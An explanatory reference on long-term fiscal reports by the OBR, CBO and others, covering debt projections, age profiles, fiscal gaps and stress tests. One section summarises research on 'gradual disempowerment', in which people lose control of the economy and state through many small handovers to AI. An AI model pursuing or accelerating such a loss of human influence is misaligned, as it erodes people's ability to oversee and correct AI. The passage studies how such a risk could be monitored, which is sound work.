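# Long-term fiscal sustainability and fiscal risk reports as a model for monitoring slow-building risks

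## What long-term fiscal reports are and who writes them

A long-term fiscal report is a public document that projects a government's spending, revenue and debt several decades ahead, assuming its present policies continue. Official bodies in several countries publish one regularly, with horizons of 30 to 75 years. The reports cover these later decades because budgets and ordinary forecasts stop after five or ten years, which is too soon to show how an ageing population affects public finances.

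Britain's long-term fiscal report comes from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that forecasts and assesses the public finances. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026), published in July, projects public sector net debt at about 95 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what the economy produces in a year) in the financial year 2030-31. If policy did not change, debt would reach about 300 per cent of GDP by 2075-76. The OBR bases this projection on population projections, the taxes people pay and the public services they use at each age, and assumptions about growth and interest rates.

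The projection measures how far present policy is from one that could last. The OBR insists that it is not a forecast, because it does not find it plausible that debt could keep rising in this way and thinks it "almost certain" that some future government would raise taxes or cut spending. The projection should therefore not be judged by whether debt reaches 300 per cent in 2076.

### Deficit, debt and what "unsustainable" means

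A government runs a deficit when it spends more in a year than it collects, and it borrows the difference. Debt is what it still owes from past borrowing. Net debt is debt minus the public sector's liquid financial assets, which it could quickly turn into cash, expressed as a share of GDP. The British government's current fiscal rules target a wider measure, public sector net financial liabilities, which also subtracts illiquid financial assets. The OBR still uses net debt for its fifty-year work because it expects little future borrowing to pay for financial assets, so the two measures should follow much the same path.

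A government's deficit consists of interest on past debt and the primary deficit, which is spending minus revenue, leaving out interest. The split is useful because past borrowing largely fixes the interest bill, while a government can change taxes and programmes now. In the OBR's baseline, the main projection with policy unchanged, Britain has a primary surplus of 1.5 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 and pays 3.1 per cent in net interest, so it borrows 1.6 per cent. By 2075-76 it has a primary deficit of 7.3 per cent and pays 12.2 per cent in net interest, so it borrows 19.5 per cent, most of it to pay interest on earlier borrowing.

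Economists quote all these quantities as shares of GDP because sums of money mislead over long periods. Prices rise, the economy grows, and the income that a government can tax grows with it. For example, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the non-partisan body that does budget analysis for the US Congress, projects that the federal deficit will grow from $1.9 trillion in 2026 to $3.1 trillion in 2036, an increase of more than 60 per cent (CBO, 2026). As a share of GDP, the same deficit rises from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent. Shares also allow comparison with the distant past. CBO projects that federal debt, at 101 per cent of GDP in 2026, will pass its 1946 record of 106 per cent. However, a share can rise in a recession simply because GDP has fallen.

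The OBR calls the public finances unsustainable when interest on past borrowing is set to take up an ever-growing share of national income. That happens when net debt keeps rising faster than national income. The definition sets no limit on the level of debt and doesn't require a balanced budget. With debt at 95 per cent of GDP and the economy growing at the OBR's long-run assumption of 3.7 per cent a year in cash terms, a government could borrow about 3.4 per cent of GDP every year without raising the debt ratio. In the baseline, borrowing is above that by 2035-36, at 4.2 per cent of GDP.

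Someone still has to judge when rising debt is set to keep rising indefinitely. The OBR calls its baseline "clearly unsustainable" from the late 2040s, when debt is only a little above 117 per cent of GDP, so its judgement depends on how fast debt is rising and why. The International Monetary Fund, whose framework the OBR quotes, uses a more demanding test. Debt is sustainable only if the primary balance needed to stabilise it, even after realistic shocks, is economically and politically feasible. That depends partly on how much tax or how few services voters will accept, which no projection can settle.

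The consequences of failing either test build gradually. Interest payments leave less money for other uses, the government has less room to borrow in an emergency, and at some point lenders may lose confidence. The OBR says that Britain has not reached that last stage and that nobody knows exactly where it begins. Interest payments are already taking money from other uses. They cost £110 billion in 2025-26, more than any area of public spending except health and welfare.

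### Who writes the reports, and under what law

The UK Parliament's *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires the OBR "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances" and to analyse that sustainability at least once every financial year. The OBR must explain its main assumptions and the main risks it considered, publish the report, lay it before Parliament and send a copy to the Treasury, Britain's finance ministry. It has a right of access to any government information that it reasonably needs. The Treasury may give guidance on timing through the Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the House of Commons must approve, but the Charter may not prescribe the OBR's methods. The OBR must base its analysis on the government's actual policies and may not consider what alternative policies would do.

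The form of the report has changed more than the duty to produce it. From 2011 the OBR published *Fiscal sustainability reports* with long-term projections. Between 2017 and 2021 it also produced a *Fiscal risks report* every two years, on threats to the public finances. A change to the Charter in January 2022 gave it more freedom over content, and since July 2022 it has combined the two in an annual *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (FRS). It still publishes the long-term projections every second year. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025), for example, updated the risk register, a regularly revised list of risks, and repeated an earlier projection that debt would pass 270 per cent of GDP by the early 2070s. The 2026 edition is the first since 2018 to cover only long-term sustainability. The Charter requires the Treasury to respond to each report.

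CBO works for Congress, which created it in 1974 to have an alternative to the figures from the president's budget office. CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026) describes a ten-year baseline, which the law requires, and annual long-term projections that extend the same tax and spending assumptions to 30 years. Before 2016 those projections focused on 25 years, according to CBO's *Major Recurring Reports*. Unlike the OBR, CBO may show the effects of alternative policies, though it makes no recommendations. CBO has also changed how it presents uncertainty. Its *The Long-Term Budget Outlook* (1999) replaced the usual single base case with 12 scenarios, because CBO could not say which set of assumptions best represented the likely future.

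Long-term projections depend heavily on what counts as "unchanged" policy. Auerbach and Gale (2026), in *An Update on the Federal Budget Outlook*, start from CBO's projection that federal debt will rise from 99 per cent of GDP to 175 per cent by 2056 under current law, which includes tax cuts that are due to expire. When they assume that Congress extends those cuts and maintains government services, projected debt reaches 211 per cent. British law mostly raises personal tax thresholds in line with prices, which over fifty years would push more and more people into higher tax bands, so the OBR assumes in its baseline that thresholds rise with earnings instead. Because a baseline depends partly on someone's decision about what present policy is, readers need to know who made that decision and how.

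The American Social Security trustees look furthest ahead. Social Security is the federal programme of old-age, survivors' and disability benefits, and the Social Security Act requires its trustees to report to Congress every year. The 2026 edition was the 86th, according to NCPSSM's *Highlights of the 2026 Report* (2026), a summary by an advocacy group for the programme. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* looks 75 years ahead because that covers the remaining lifetime of virtually everyone now in the system. Its summary measure is the actuarial deficit, roughly the average change in income or costs that would balance the programme over that period. For 2026 to 2100 the trustees put it at 4.42 per cent of taxable payroll (the earnings on which people pay the Social Security tax), up from 3.82 per cent a year earlier. The largest cause of the increase was that the trustees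 assumed fewer births.

The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) says that four of the six trustees, including the Secretary of the Treasury, hold the post because they hold high federal office. The other two seats are for representatives of the public and have been vacant since July 2015. The trustees are therefore not an independent watchdog like Britain's. Finance ministries write the Australian and New Zealand reports. In the European Union, the Commission works with officials from the member states on an *Ageing Report*, which projects the cost of pensions, health and long-term care and supplies figures for the Commission's separate work on debt. A legal duty to publish can evidently keep a report going for decades without an independent author, though it may not make people believe the report.

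| Report | Author | Horizon | Frequency | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fiscal risks and sustainability report* (UK) | OBR | 50 years | Annual; full projections every two years | Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 |
| *Long-Term Budget Outlook* (US) | CBO | 30 years | Annual | Congressional Budget Act of 1974, for CBO and the baseline that the outlook extends |
| *OASDI Trustees Report* (US) | Social Security trustees | 75 years | Annual | Social Security Act |
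| *Ageing Report* (EU) | European Commission and Economic Policy Committee | About 50 years | Every three years | Mandate from EU finance ministers |
| *Intergenerational Report* (Australia) | Treasury | 40 years | At least every five years | Charter of Budget Honesty Act 1998 |
| Long-term fiscal statement (New Zealand) | Treasury | At least 40 years | At least every four years | Public Finance Act 1989 |

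### What makes a risk slow-building

Governments need a separate report for slow-building risks because the yearly changes are too small for their usual warning systems to pick up. In the OBR's baseline, net debt rises from 95 to 98 per cent of GDP in the five years after 2030-31, or about half a percentage point a year. In the last ten years of the projection it rises by 85 points. The ageing behind much of this is slower still, with the median age in Britain rising from 40 to 49 in half a century, or about two months a year. Ordinary forecast revisions can easily hide changes that small. CRFB, an American group that campaigns for lower deficits, made the same complaint about ten-year projections in the 2010s, when federal debt appeared to rise only modestly within the decade and steeply after it.

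The costs also arrive after the people who could have prevented them have left office. The OBR projects that Britain will not return to a primary deficit until 2034-35, so a government elected in 2029 could serve a full five-year term and see little sign of trouble. To hold debt at 95 per cent of GDP in the mid-2070s, Britain would have to improve its primary balance by 3.8 per cent of GDP if it acted in 2031-32, but by 8 per cent if it waited until the early 2050s. Many people who are now too young to vote would bear the larger adjustment.

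A slow-building risk also offers no single event to react to. Nothing happens on the day that debt passes 100 or 150 per cent of GDP. Social Security is an exception, because American law lets the programme pay full benefits only while its trust funds have reserves. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees expect the retirement fund to run out in the last quarter of 2032, after which its income would cover 78 per cent of scheduled benefits. Legislators can argue about that date and percentage more easily than about a gradual trend.

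Few risks are purely of this kind. The OBR attributes most of the rise in British debt over the past twenty years to sudden shocks: the financial crisis, the Covid pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. Debt rose sharply with each shock and did not fall back before the next. The risk register in the OBR's 2025 report therefore treats shocks, longer-term trends and government policy separately. Trends and shocks still interact, since a government that has let its debt rise gradually has less room to borrow in the next emergency.

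### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) are creating another slow-building risk, called gradual disempowerment. People shape the economy, the state and culture through their work, votes, purchases and decisions, and they could lose this influence through many small handovers to AI systems, without any sudden takeover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the economy, the state and culture serve people for two reasons: people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, and none of them can run without human labour and thought. As AI takes over more of the work, both reasons weaken, and a loss of influence in one area makes losses in the others more likely. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the result could be effectively irreversible and could even end in human extinction.

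If they are right, the process would have the features that make public debt hard to manage. Each handover would be small and would usually look sensible to the firm or ministry that made it. GDP might grow quickly throughout, so the usual statistics would look reassuring. Correction would become harder over time, because the people who wanted it would have less and less leverage. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking measures such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Fiscal watchdogs already do something similar for debt. They publish the same quantities at regular intervals under stated assumptions. Britain's watchdog also has a legal right to government data, and the finance ministry has to reply to it.

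The analogy is weakest on measurement. Statisticians can largely agree on last year's net debt, which has an accounting definition and a unit, even when they disagree about the next fifty years. Human influence has no such unit, and Kulveit and colleagues concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point to measure against. Private companies would also hold much of the relevant information, whereas the OBR has a right of access only to information held by ministers and government departments.

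## How a fifty-year debt projection is made

A long-term debt projection starts with the number of people at each age. Forecasters use this to estimate how many people will work and how much they will produce, then how much tax the population will pay and how much its public services will cost. Spending minus tax gives the primary deficit, and a running total of primary deficits and interest gives the debt. The arithmetic is simple, but choosing the assumptions is hard, and a few of them largely determine the result.

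The OBR takes the first five years from its ordinary forecast of March 2026, which ends in 2030-31. It then assumes the economy runs at its normal capacity for the remaining 45 years, so the budget balance of 2030-31 carries forward into every later year. That balance is a primary surplus of 1.5 per cent of GDP, the largest since 2000-01, and it depends on planned tightening that the government has not yet carried out. Recent governments have repeatedly postponed similar plans. If the primary balance stayed at its 2025-26 level, a deficit of 1.4 per cent of GDP, the permanent tightening needed for debt to be 95 per cent of GDP in 2075-76 would almost double, from 3.8 to 7.3 per cent of GDP.

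### People and output

The population figures come from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS). Its statisticians take the number of people at each age, make everyone a year older, subtract the expected deaths and add births and net migrants. They repeat this for every year of the projection. In the April 2026 projection, which the OBR uses, they assume about 1.4 children per woman and net immigration of 230,000 people a year. Deaths exceed births in every year from 2026, so the population grows only through immigration. It peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s and falls to about 71.5 million by 2075.

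The population's age mix matters more to the projection than its size. For every 100 adults below the state pension age, Britain has had about 30 above it since the 1970s. By 2075 it will have more than 40, even though the pension age rises to 69. People aged 80 and over will make up 12 per cent of the population, compared with 5 per cent in 2025. A larger population would not necessarily reduce debt. The OBR modelled a scenario with more births and longer lives, which adds 9 million people by 2075, and debt ended up higher by about 40 per cent of GDP. Children need schooling long before they pay tax, and most of the extra years of life come after retirement.

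The OBR next estimates how many of these people will work. It projects a participation rate for each age group, allowing for trends such as later retirement. For example, it expects the share of people aged 65 to 69 who work or look for work to rise from under 30 per cent to nearly 45 per cent by the mid-2040s. Ageing eventually outweighs these trends, and projected employment falls from about 61 per cent of people aged 16 and over to just over 58 per cent in 2075. Since the workforce hardly grows over the period, nearly all economic growth has to come from higher productivity, or output per hour worked.

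The OBR assumes that productivity grows by 1.4 per cent a year on average, which doubles output per hour in fifty years. It uses a standard growth model:

output = A × (private capital)^α × (public capital)^β × (hours worked)^(1 − α − β)

Here A is total factor productivity, the efficiency with which an economy combines labour and capital. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input: two-thirds for hours worked, one-tenth for public capital and the rest for private capital. In the long run, total factor productivity grows by 1 per cent a year. More business capital per hour adds about 0.4 percentage points to labour productivity growth, and more public capital adds between 0.1 and 0.2. Together, these bring labour productivity growth to 1.5 per cent a year, up from 1.0 per cent ten years earlier.

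The OBR sets the largest of these numbers, the growth of total factor productivity, by judgement rather than deriving it from the model, and past growth rates support very different figures. Output per hour grew by about 2.5 per cent a year between 1975 and 2007 but has grown by only about 0.5 per cent a year since the financial crisis. Assuming 1.4 per cent therefore means assuming that much of the recent slowdown will end.

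Faster growth might also do little to reduce debt. If total factor productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year, debt would reach about 180 per cent of GDP in 2075-76 instead of 300, but the OBR gets that result by holding much of public spending at the level it had projected for a slower-growing economy. When it lets spending keep pace with GDP, as British governments have broadly done since the war, debt ends only slightly below the baseline. As people become richer, they tend to want better hospitals and schools, and the staff who work there want higher pay.

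### Taxes and services at each age

The OBR estimates spending and revenue from the population using age profiles, which show the average amount the government spends on, or collects from, a person at each age. It bases these profiles on tax records, health service data and household surveys. Health spending per person stays fairly flat until the mid-50s and then climbs, while social care costs rise steeply after 80. Income tax payments peak at around 45. Across all taxes and services, the average person starts to pay in more than they receive at about 21, makes their largest net contribution in their early 50s, and becomes a net recipient again at about 67. By 82, close to the average life expectancy, they have received roughly as much as they have paid in.

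The projection multiplies each amount by the number of people of that age and adds up the results:

total in a given year = sum over all ages of (average amount at that age × number of people of that age)

The amounts per person rise with the economy, so most taxes and programmes would stay at a constant share of GDP if the mix of ages never changed. Inheritance tax shows the effect of ageing most clearly, because it falls mainly on the estates of people who die after 80. The share of people over 80 more than doubles, and inheritance tax rises from 0.4 to 0.9 per cent of GDP. Education spending falls because there are fewer children.

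| Per cent of GDP | 2030-31 | 2075-76 |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 8.4 | 13.5 |
| State pension | 5.0 | 8.6 |
| Adult social care | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Education | 4.3 | 3.4 |
| Other welfare benefits | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Defence | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Everything else except interest | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| **Total primary spending** | **39.8** | **48.6** |
| **Total primary receipts** | **41.3** | **41.3** |
| **Primary deficit** | **−1.5** | **7.3** |

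Nearly all the upward pressure on debt comes from spending. Ageing slightly raises tax receipts, since more workers are at the ages when people earn most and more large estates pass to heirs, but the move away from petrol and other sources of carbon emissions lowers receipts by a similar amount. Defence spending rises because the government has committed to spend 3.5 per cent of GDP on it by 2035, not because of ageing.

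The weakness of an age profile is that it treats a 70-year-old in 2070 much like a 70-year-old today. People may retire later and stay healthy longer, in which case they would pay more tax and need less care. But earnings may stop rising with age if more older workers compete for the same senior jobs. The OBR acknowledges both possibilities and adjusts for some changes, for instance by assuming that people spend half of any extra years of life in good health. If all those years were healthy and chronic illness became no more common at any given age, health spending would reach 12 per cent of GDP. If they were all spent in poor health and chronic illness increased twice as fast as the OBR assumes, it would reach 15 per cent.

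### Health costs that outgrow the economy

Ageing explains only part of the rise in health spending. The OBR assumes that health spending grows by about 2.5 per cent a year after inflation, compared with about 1.5 per cent for GDP. Changes in the age and health of the population contribute 0.4 percentage points of that growth. Rising incomes contribute 1.2 points, because international evidence suggests that health spending rises by 0.8 per cent when national income rises by 1 per cent. What the OBR calls other cost pressures contribute the remaining 1 point.

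One extra percentage point of growth a year compounds. Spending that starts at 8.4 per cent of GDP and grows by 2.5 per cent a year, in an economy growing by 1.5 per cent, reaches 8.4 × (1.025 ÷ 1.015)^45, or about 13 per cent of GDP, after 45 years.

In 2024 the OBR attributed about three-quarters of the other cost pressures to the Baumol effect. When workers elsewhere produce more each year and their wages rise, hospitals must raise nurses' pay to keep them, even if each nurse can still look after only about the same number of patients. Treatment then becomes more expensive compared with other things. The OBR attributed the rest of the pressures to the spread of chronic illness and to new treatments.

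Advanced economies have seen such cost pressures for decades, which is a good reason to include them. It is much less certain that they will continue for another half-century, because new technology could make health workers more productive, or governments could hold costs down. Without the extra point, health spending would reach about 9 per cent of GDP and debt about 190 per cent. The assumption therefore accounts for about 110 of the 300 points of final debt, so the projected debt is not the result of ageing alone.

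### From deficits to debt

In cash, this year's debt is last year's debt plus the interest on it plus this year's primary deficit. Dividing everything by this year's GDP gives the equation behind every debt projection:

debt this year = debt last year × (1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) + primary deficit

Debt and the primary deficit are measured as shares of GDP, and growth is the growth of GDP in cash terms, including inflation. Interest adds to existing debt, while growth shrinks that debt relative to GDP. If the interest and growth rates are equal, the debt ratio rises by exactly the primary deficit. If the interest rate is half a point above the growth rate, a government needs a primary surplus of about 0.5 per cent of GDP to keep its debt steady at 95 per cent of GDP, and about 1.5 per cent to keep it steady at 300 per cent.

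The OBR assumes that the interest rate settles about half a percentage point above the growth rate. This is the difference between the return that investors now demand on long-dated government bonds, about 2 per cent above inflation, and the OBR's projection of real growth, just under 1.5 per cent. Outside the world wars, the gap in Britain has averaged between zero and half a point over the long run, but the interest rate has ranged from 10 points above growth in the early 1930s to more than 10 points below it in the mid-1970s. The OBR also assumes that the interest rate stays the same however high debt rises, though it relaxes this assumption in its stress tests.

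In the last decade of the baseline, debt rises from 215 per cent of GDP in 2065-66 to 300 per cent in 2075-76, while the primary deficit rises from 5.1 to 7.3 per cent. The table below applies the equation to that decade. It is this reference's own rough calculation, which assumes that the primary deficit rises by the same amount each year and that the interest rate exceeds the growth rate by 0.8 percentage points.

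| Year | Debt at start | Added by interest above growth | Primary deficit | Debt at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2066-67 | 215.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 222.0 |
| 2067-68 | 222.0 | 1.8 | 5.5 | 229.4 |
| 2068-69 | 229.4 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 237.0 |
| 2069-70 | 237.0 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 244.8 |
| 2070-71 | 244.8 | 2.0 | 6.2 | 253.0 |
| 2071-72 | 253.0 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 261.4 |
| 2072-73 | 261.4 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 270.2 |
| 2073-74 | 270.2 | 2.2 | 6.9 | 279.2 |
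| 2074-75 | 279.2 | 2.2 | 7.1 | 288.5 |
| 2075-76 | 288.5 | 2.3 | 7.3 | 298.1 |

The result is within two points of the published figure. With the half-point gap that the OBR describes, the same calculation gives only 290 per cent. Part of the difference is probably because the simple equation omits items such as interest on money borrowed during the year and student loans, which add more to debt than to measured borrowing. A gap of 0.8 points reproduces the published results better, so the later rough calculations also use it.

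Primary deficits account for about 63 points of the decade's rise in the debt ratio, and the excess of interest over growth accounts for about 20. Primary deficits contribute more, even though most borrowing in 2075-76 pays interest, because growth offsets most of the interest. In that year interest costs 12.2 per cent of GDP, while growth lowers the ratio of existing debt to GDP by about 10 points.

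### What "unchanged policy" means

The OBR's baseline uses explicit long-term commitments where they exist, such as the defence target or the planned rises in the state pension age. Most policies have no such commitment. For these, the OBR assumes that each tax and programme keeps its 2030-31 share of GDP, apart from the effects of ageing and the other pressures it has identified. It therefore assumes that benefits and tax thresholds rise with average earnings.

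The choice matters most for income tax, because the OBR expects earnings to grow 1.7 percentage points a year faster than prices. If thresholds rose with prices, as the law mostly provides, the income at which people start to pay income tax would fall from 29 per cent of average earnings in 2030-31 to 14 per cent in 2075-76, and the threshold for the 40 per cent higher rate would fall from 117 to 56 per cent. Income tax would bring in 18 per cent of GDP instead of 12, and debt would end at about 150 per cent of GDP, half the baseline figure.

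About two-thirds of the income distribution would also be above the higher-rate threshold, compared with a quarter in the baseline. Even a full-time worker on the minimum wage would pay the higher rate from the late 2060s. Many people would respond by working less. The OBR estimates the loss as equivalent to about 2 million workers, although it calls the calculation stylised. It scales up an earlier estimate of 130,000 for a recent freeze in thresholds, assuming that a change four times as large has sixteen times the effect. The debt figure of 150 per cent does not account for this reduction in work.

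A reasonable objection to the OBR's choice is that governments have not been raising thresholds with earnings. They have frozen most of them in cash terms since 2021-22, which is harsher than the law requires, and the higher-rate threshold has been falling relative to earnings for 35 years. The OBR replies that earnings and prices have grown at similar rates since about 2010, so recent practice is a poor guide to decades in which earnings grow much faster than prices. It also wants to test whether the present tax system is sustainable, and a system that taxes minimum-wage workers at 40 per cent would not be the present one. That is a good reason for the baseline, but it means that "unchanged policy" includes a long series of threshold increases that no law requires.

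The same applies to working-age and other non-pension benefits, which by law mostly rise with prices. If they did so for fifty years, they would lose more than half their value relative to earnings, and debt would end at about 210 per cent of GDP.

| Assumption | Debt in 2075-76, per cent of GDP | Tightening from 2031-32 for debt of 95 per cent, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 3.8 |
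| State pension rises with earnings, without the extra guarantees of present policy | 260 | 3.1 |
| Non-pension benefits rise with prices | 210 | 2.2 |
| No extra cost pressures in health | 190 | 1.8 |
| Personal tax thresholds rise with prices | 150 | 1.1 |

The OBR changes one policy assumption at a time, and debt still rises in every case. But the price rule for thresholds takes 150 points off final debt and the price rule for benefits takes off 90, so the two together would leave debt at about 60 per cent of GDP, well below its present level. This sum is again rough, and it ignores any effect on work. It suggests that following the default rules in British law for fifty years would remove the debt problem, but in a way that voters would be unlikely to accept.

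### Current law in the United States

CBO follows a stricter rule and assumes that a tax cut with an expiry date will expire. Its February 2026 projections, summarised in the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Debt Rises to 175% of GDP Under CBO’s Long-Term Outlook*, put federal debt at 129 per cent of GDP in 2040 and 175 per cent in 2056. Annual interest payments rise from 3.2 to 6.9 per cent of GDP.

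The American primary deficit, unlike Britain's, stays at around 2 per cent of GDP. The population is ageing there too, and the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports that Social Security and the major health programmes together grow by 2.9 per cent of GDP. Other spending falls by 1.8 per cent of GDP and revenue rises by 1.6 per cent, which offsets this growth. Much of the extra revenue comes from expiring tax cuts and from "real bracket creep", in which incomes grow faster than prices and move people into higher tax bands. CBO's baseline includes bracket creep, which the OBR excludes from its own.

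Primary deficits, flat at about 2 per cent of GDP for thirty-one years, account for a little over 60 points of the 76-point rise in the debt ratio. Interest contributes less because, according to Auerbach and Gale, the interest rate does not exceed the growth rate until 2031. The gap then keeps widening, which worsens the outlook beyond 2056.

A current-law rule suits an agency that serves a divided legislature. CBO does not have to guess which tax cuts Congress will renew, and anyone can check its baseline against the statute book. When Congress renews a tax cut, the cost appears as a change from the baseline. But Congress often renews expiring measures, so the baseline can describe a future that few people expect. The effect on the projection can be large. Auerbach and Gale project debt of 211 per cent of GDP in 2056, compared with CBO's 175 per cent.

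Different policy assumptions already change the debt projection within ten years. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CBO’s February 2026 Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) estimates that debt could reach 131 per cent of GDP in 2036, compared with 120 per cent in CBO's baseline, if Congress makes the temporary tax cuts permanent and revives some health insurance subsidies, and the Supreme Court strikes down many of the new tariffs. CBO had counted on tariffs to reduce deficits by $3 trillion over ten years, but the Court ruled against some of them within weeks, so part of CBO's "current law" was out of date. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues in *CBO’s Long-Term Outlook Underscores the Need for Immediate Fiscal Reform* that methods that make the ten-year outlook look better than it is carry over into the thirty-year one.

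CBO has a strict rule of following current law, but the rule still needs exceptions, and each one is a judgement about what is realistic. For example, CBO's baseline assumes that Social Security will keep paying full benefits after its trust fund runs out. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reports that following the law in this case would lower debt in 2036 by $3.4 trillion.

These differences make it unwise to compare headline figures across countries. The OBR projects British debt at 154 per cent of GDP in the mid-2050s, and CBO projects American federal debt at about 175 per cent. The American figure includes decades of bracket creep that the British one leaves out, so the underlying American position is weaker than it looks from the two figures. Readers are best protected by seeing more than one version of a projection. CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative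 Scenarios for the Economy* set out eight scenarios in 2025, two of them with different budget policies.

### The fiscal gap

A debt ratio fifty years away is hard to act on. Finance ministers can more easily use the fiscal gap, which converts that ratio into the permanent improvement in the primary balance that would bring debt to a chosen level in a chosen year.

The formula follows from the debt equation. Suppose that the government improves its primary balance by 1 per cent of GDP every year, starting in 2031-32. The first year's improvement lowers debt by 1 point at once. It also saves interest in every later year, so by 2075-76 it has lowered debt by more than 1 point. The second year's improvement has one year less to build up, and so on. If interest exceeds growth by a margin x, the total effect after n years is

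F = [(1 + x)^n − 1] ÷ x

and the fiscal gap is the excess debt divided by F.

In Britain's baseline, debt in 2075-76 is 205 percentage points above the target of 95 per cent of GDP. With x at 0.008 and n at 45 years, F is 53.9, so the required adjustment is 205 ÷ 53.9, or 3.8 per cent of GDP. This estimate matches the OBR's result. It is roughly what companies pay in tax on their onshore profits, and the adjustment would come on top of the tightening the government already plans for the next five years.

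The American figure is smaller. Auerbach and Gale calculate that holding federal debt to 99 per cent of GDP in 2056 would require tax rises or spending cuts worth 2.33 per cent of GDP a year from 2027, or about $707 billion a year in today's economy. Raising that through income tax alone would mean collecting 27 per cent more income tax. The estimate is lower because it assumes current law, under which some tax cuts expire. If they were renewed, debt would exceed the target by more, and increasing the estimate in proportion gives roughly 3.4 per cent of GDP.

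### What delay costs

Delay raises the fiscal gap because the government has fewer years to remove the same excess. The OBR compares three ways of reaching 95 per cent in 2075-76. The right-hand column gives this reference's rough version of each.

| Path | Published tightening, per cent of GDP | Rough calculation |
|---|---|---|
| All at once in 2031-32 | 3.8 | 205 ÷ 53.9 = 3.8 |
| All at once in 2052-53 | About 8 | 205 ÷ 26.3 = 7.8 |
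| In equal steps every ten years from 2031-32 | 7.3 by the end | 5 × (205 ÷ 142.6) = 7.2 |

A government that waits until 2052-53 has 24 years instead of 45, so F falls by half and the tightening doubles. About 8 per cent of GDP is nearly as much as the whole departmental budget for health. In the phased version, each step is about 1.5 per cent of GDP. The first step is in effect for 45 years but the last for only five, which is why the total has to be so large.

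In these figures, delay roughly doubles the tightening needed each year but raises the total by only about a tenth. Tightening by 3.8 per cent of GDP for 45 years adds up to 171 per cent of one year's GDP, and tightening by 7.8 per cent for 24 years adds up to 187 per cent. The yearly amount rises mostly because a similar total is spread over fewer years, when different people will be paying.

Whether that is unfair is debatable. On the OBR's assumptions, people in the 2060s will be much richer than people today, so one could argue that they can better afford the bill. The OBR points out that the figures leave out the risks that waiting could raise interest rates or cause investors to suddenly lose confidence. The case for acting early rests more on those risks, and on the difficulty of cutting spending or raising taxes by 8 per cent of GDP in a single year, than on the doubled figure.

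### Which debt level, and by when?

Calculating a fiscal gap requires a target for debt, and the OBR acknowledges that economists have not agreed on the right level. Greece had a debt crisis with debt at about 150 per cent of GDP and Ireland had one at 90 per cent, while Japan has avoided one with debt above 200 per cent. British governments have not aimed for a particular level since 2008, when they dropped a rule that set it at 40 per cent. A critic could therefore say that the fiscal gap looks precise only because someone has chosen a debt target.

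The OBR uses two debt targets, 95 per cent of GDP, where debt is now, and 40 per cent, where it was before the financial crisis. Choosing the lower target raises the required tightening from 3.8 to 4.9 per cent of GDP. The difference is surprisingly small because the government has 45 years to remove the extra 55 points. Over ten years, removing them would take more than 5 per cent of GDP a year, so the choice of target would matter far more. Over the 45 years, productivity assumptions have a much larger effect than the choice of target, with the required tightening ranging from 1.8 to 8.6 per cent of GDP.

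The European Commission publishes two similar measures for members of the European Union. Its S1 indicator is the immediate and permanent improvement that would bring debt to 60 per cent of GDP by a fixed year, 2070 in recent editions. The Commission can justify the 60 per cent limit by pointing to the EU treaties, which governments have signed, although there is no special economic reason for that number. A British S1 for 2075-76 would be about 4.5 per cent of GDP, between the two figures that the OBR gives.

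S2 is the immediate and permanent improvement in the primary balance that would stop debt from growing without limit, after counting all future costs of ageing. It has no target debt level or end date, so it avoids a weakness of measures that stop in a fixed year, which a government can meet while its debt is still rising. If Britain tightened by 3.8 per cent of GDP in 2031-32, debt would fall to about 50 per cent of GDP by the mid-2050s and then climb back to the target of 95 per cent by 2075-76. There would still be a primary deficit of 3.5 per cent of GDP that year, and debt would be rising by about 4 points a year.

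An endless horizon gives great weight to years that nobody can project. If Britain's primary deficit stayed at 7.3 per cent of GDP for ever after 2075-76, with the interest rate 0.8 points above growth, S2 would be roughly 6.8 per cent of GDP. To satisfy it, the government would have to pay off its entire debt and build up net assets of about 65 per cent of GDP by 2075-76, to help pay for deficits in the centuries after that. S2 can also be low for a country whose debt is stable but very high, so the Commission reads it alongside S1.

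## Stress tests and risk registers

The baseline projection assumes that for fifty years the economy grows steadily, no bank fails, and lenders charge the same interest rate whether debt is 95 or 300 per cent of GDP. In practice, debt moves in jumps. In its *Fiscal risks report* (2021), the OBR expected British debt to reach 107 per cent of GDP in 2021-22, up from 27 per cent in 2000-01. Two-thirds of that increase came in four years, two during the financial crisis and two during the Covid pandemic.

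Fiscal watchdogs use stress tests and risk registers to allow for such jumps. A stress test calculates what a specified shock would do to debt. A risk register lists many possible shocks and trends, with a judgement of how likely and how costly each one is. A stress test can show how several problems would combine, but it covers only the events chosen for modelling. A register covers far more risks but usually treats each one separately.

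### Three additions to the baseline

The OBR's 2026 report makes the baseline less favourable in three cumulative steps. The table shows the first two. The figure of 490 is the OBR's 540 minus the 50 points it attributes to shocks.

| Scenario | Debt in 2075-76, per cent of GDP | Tightening from 2031-32 for debt of 95 per cent, per cent of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 300 | 3.8 |
| Worse starting deficit | About 490 | 7.3 |
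| Worse starting deficit and a major shock every nine years | 540 | 8.2 |

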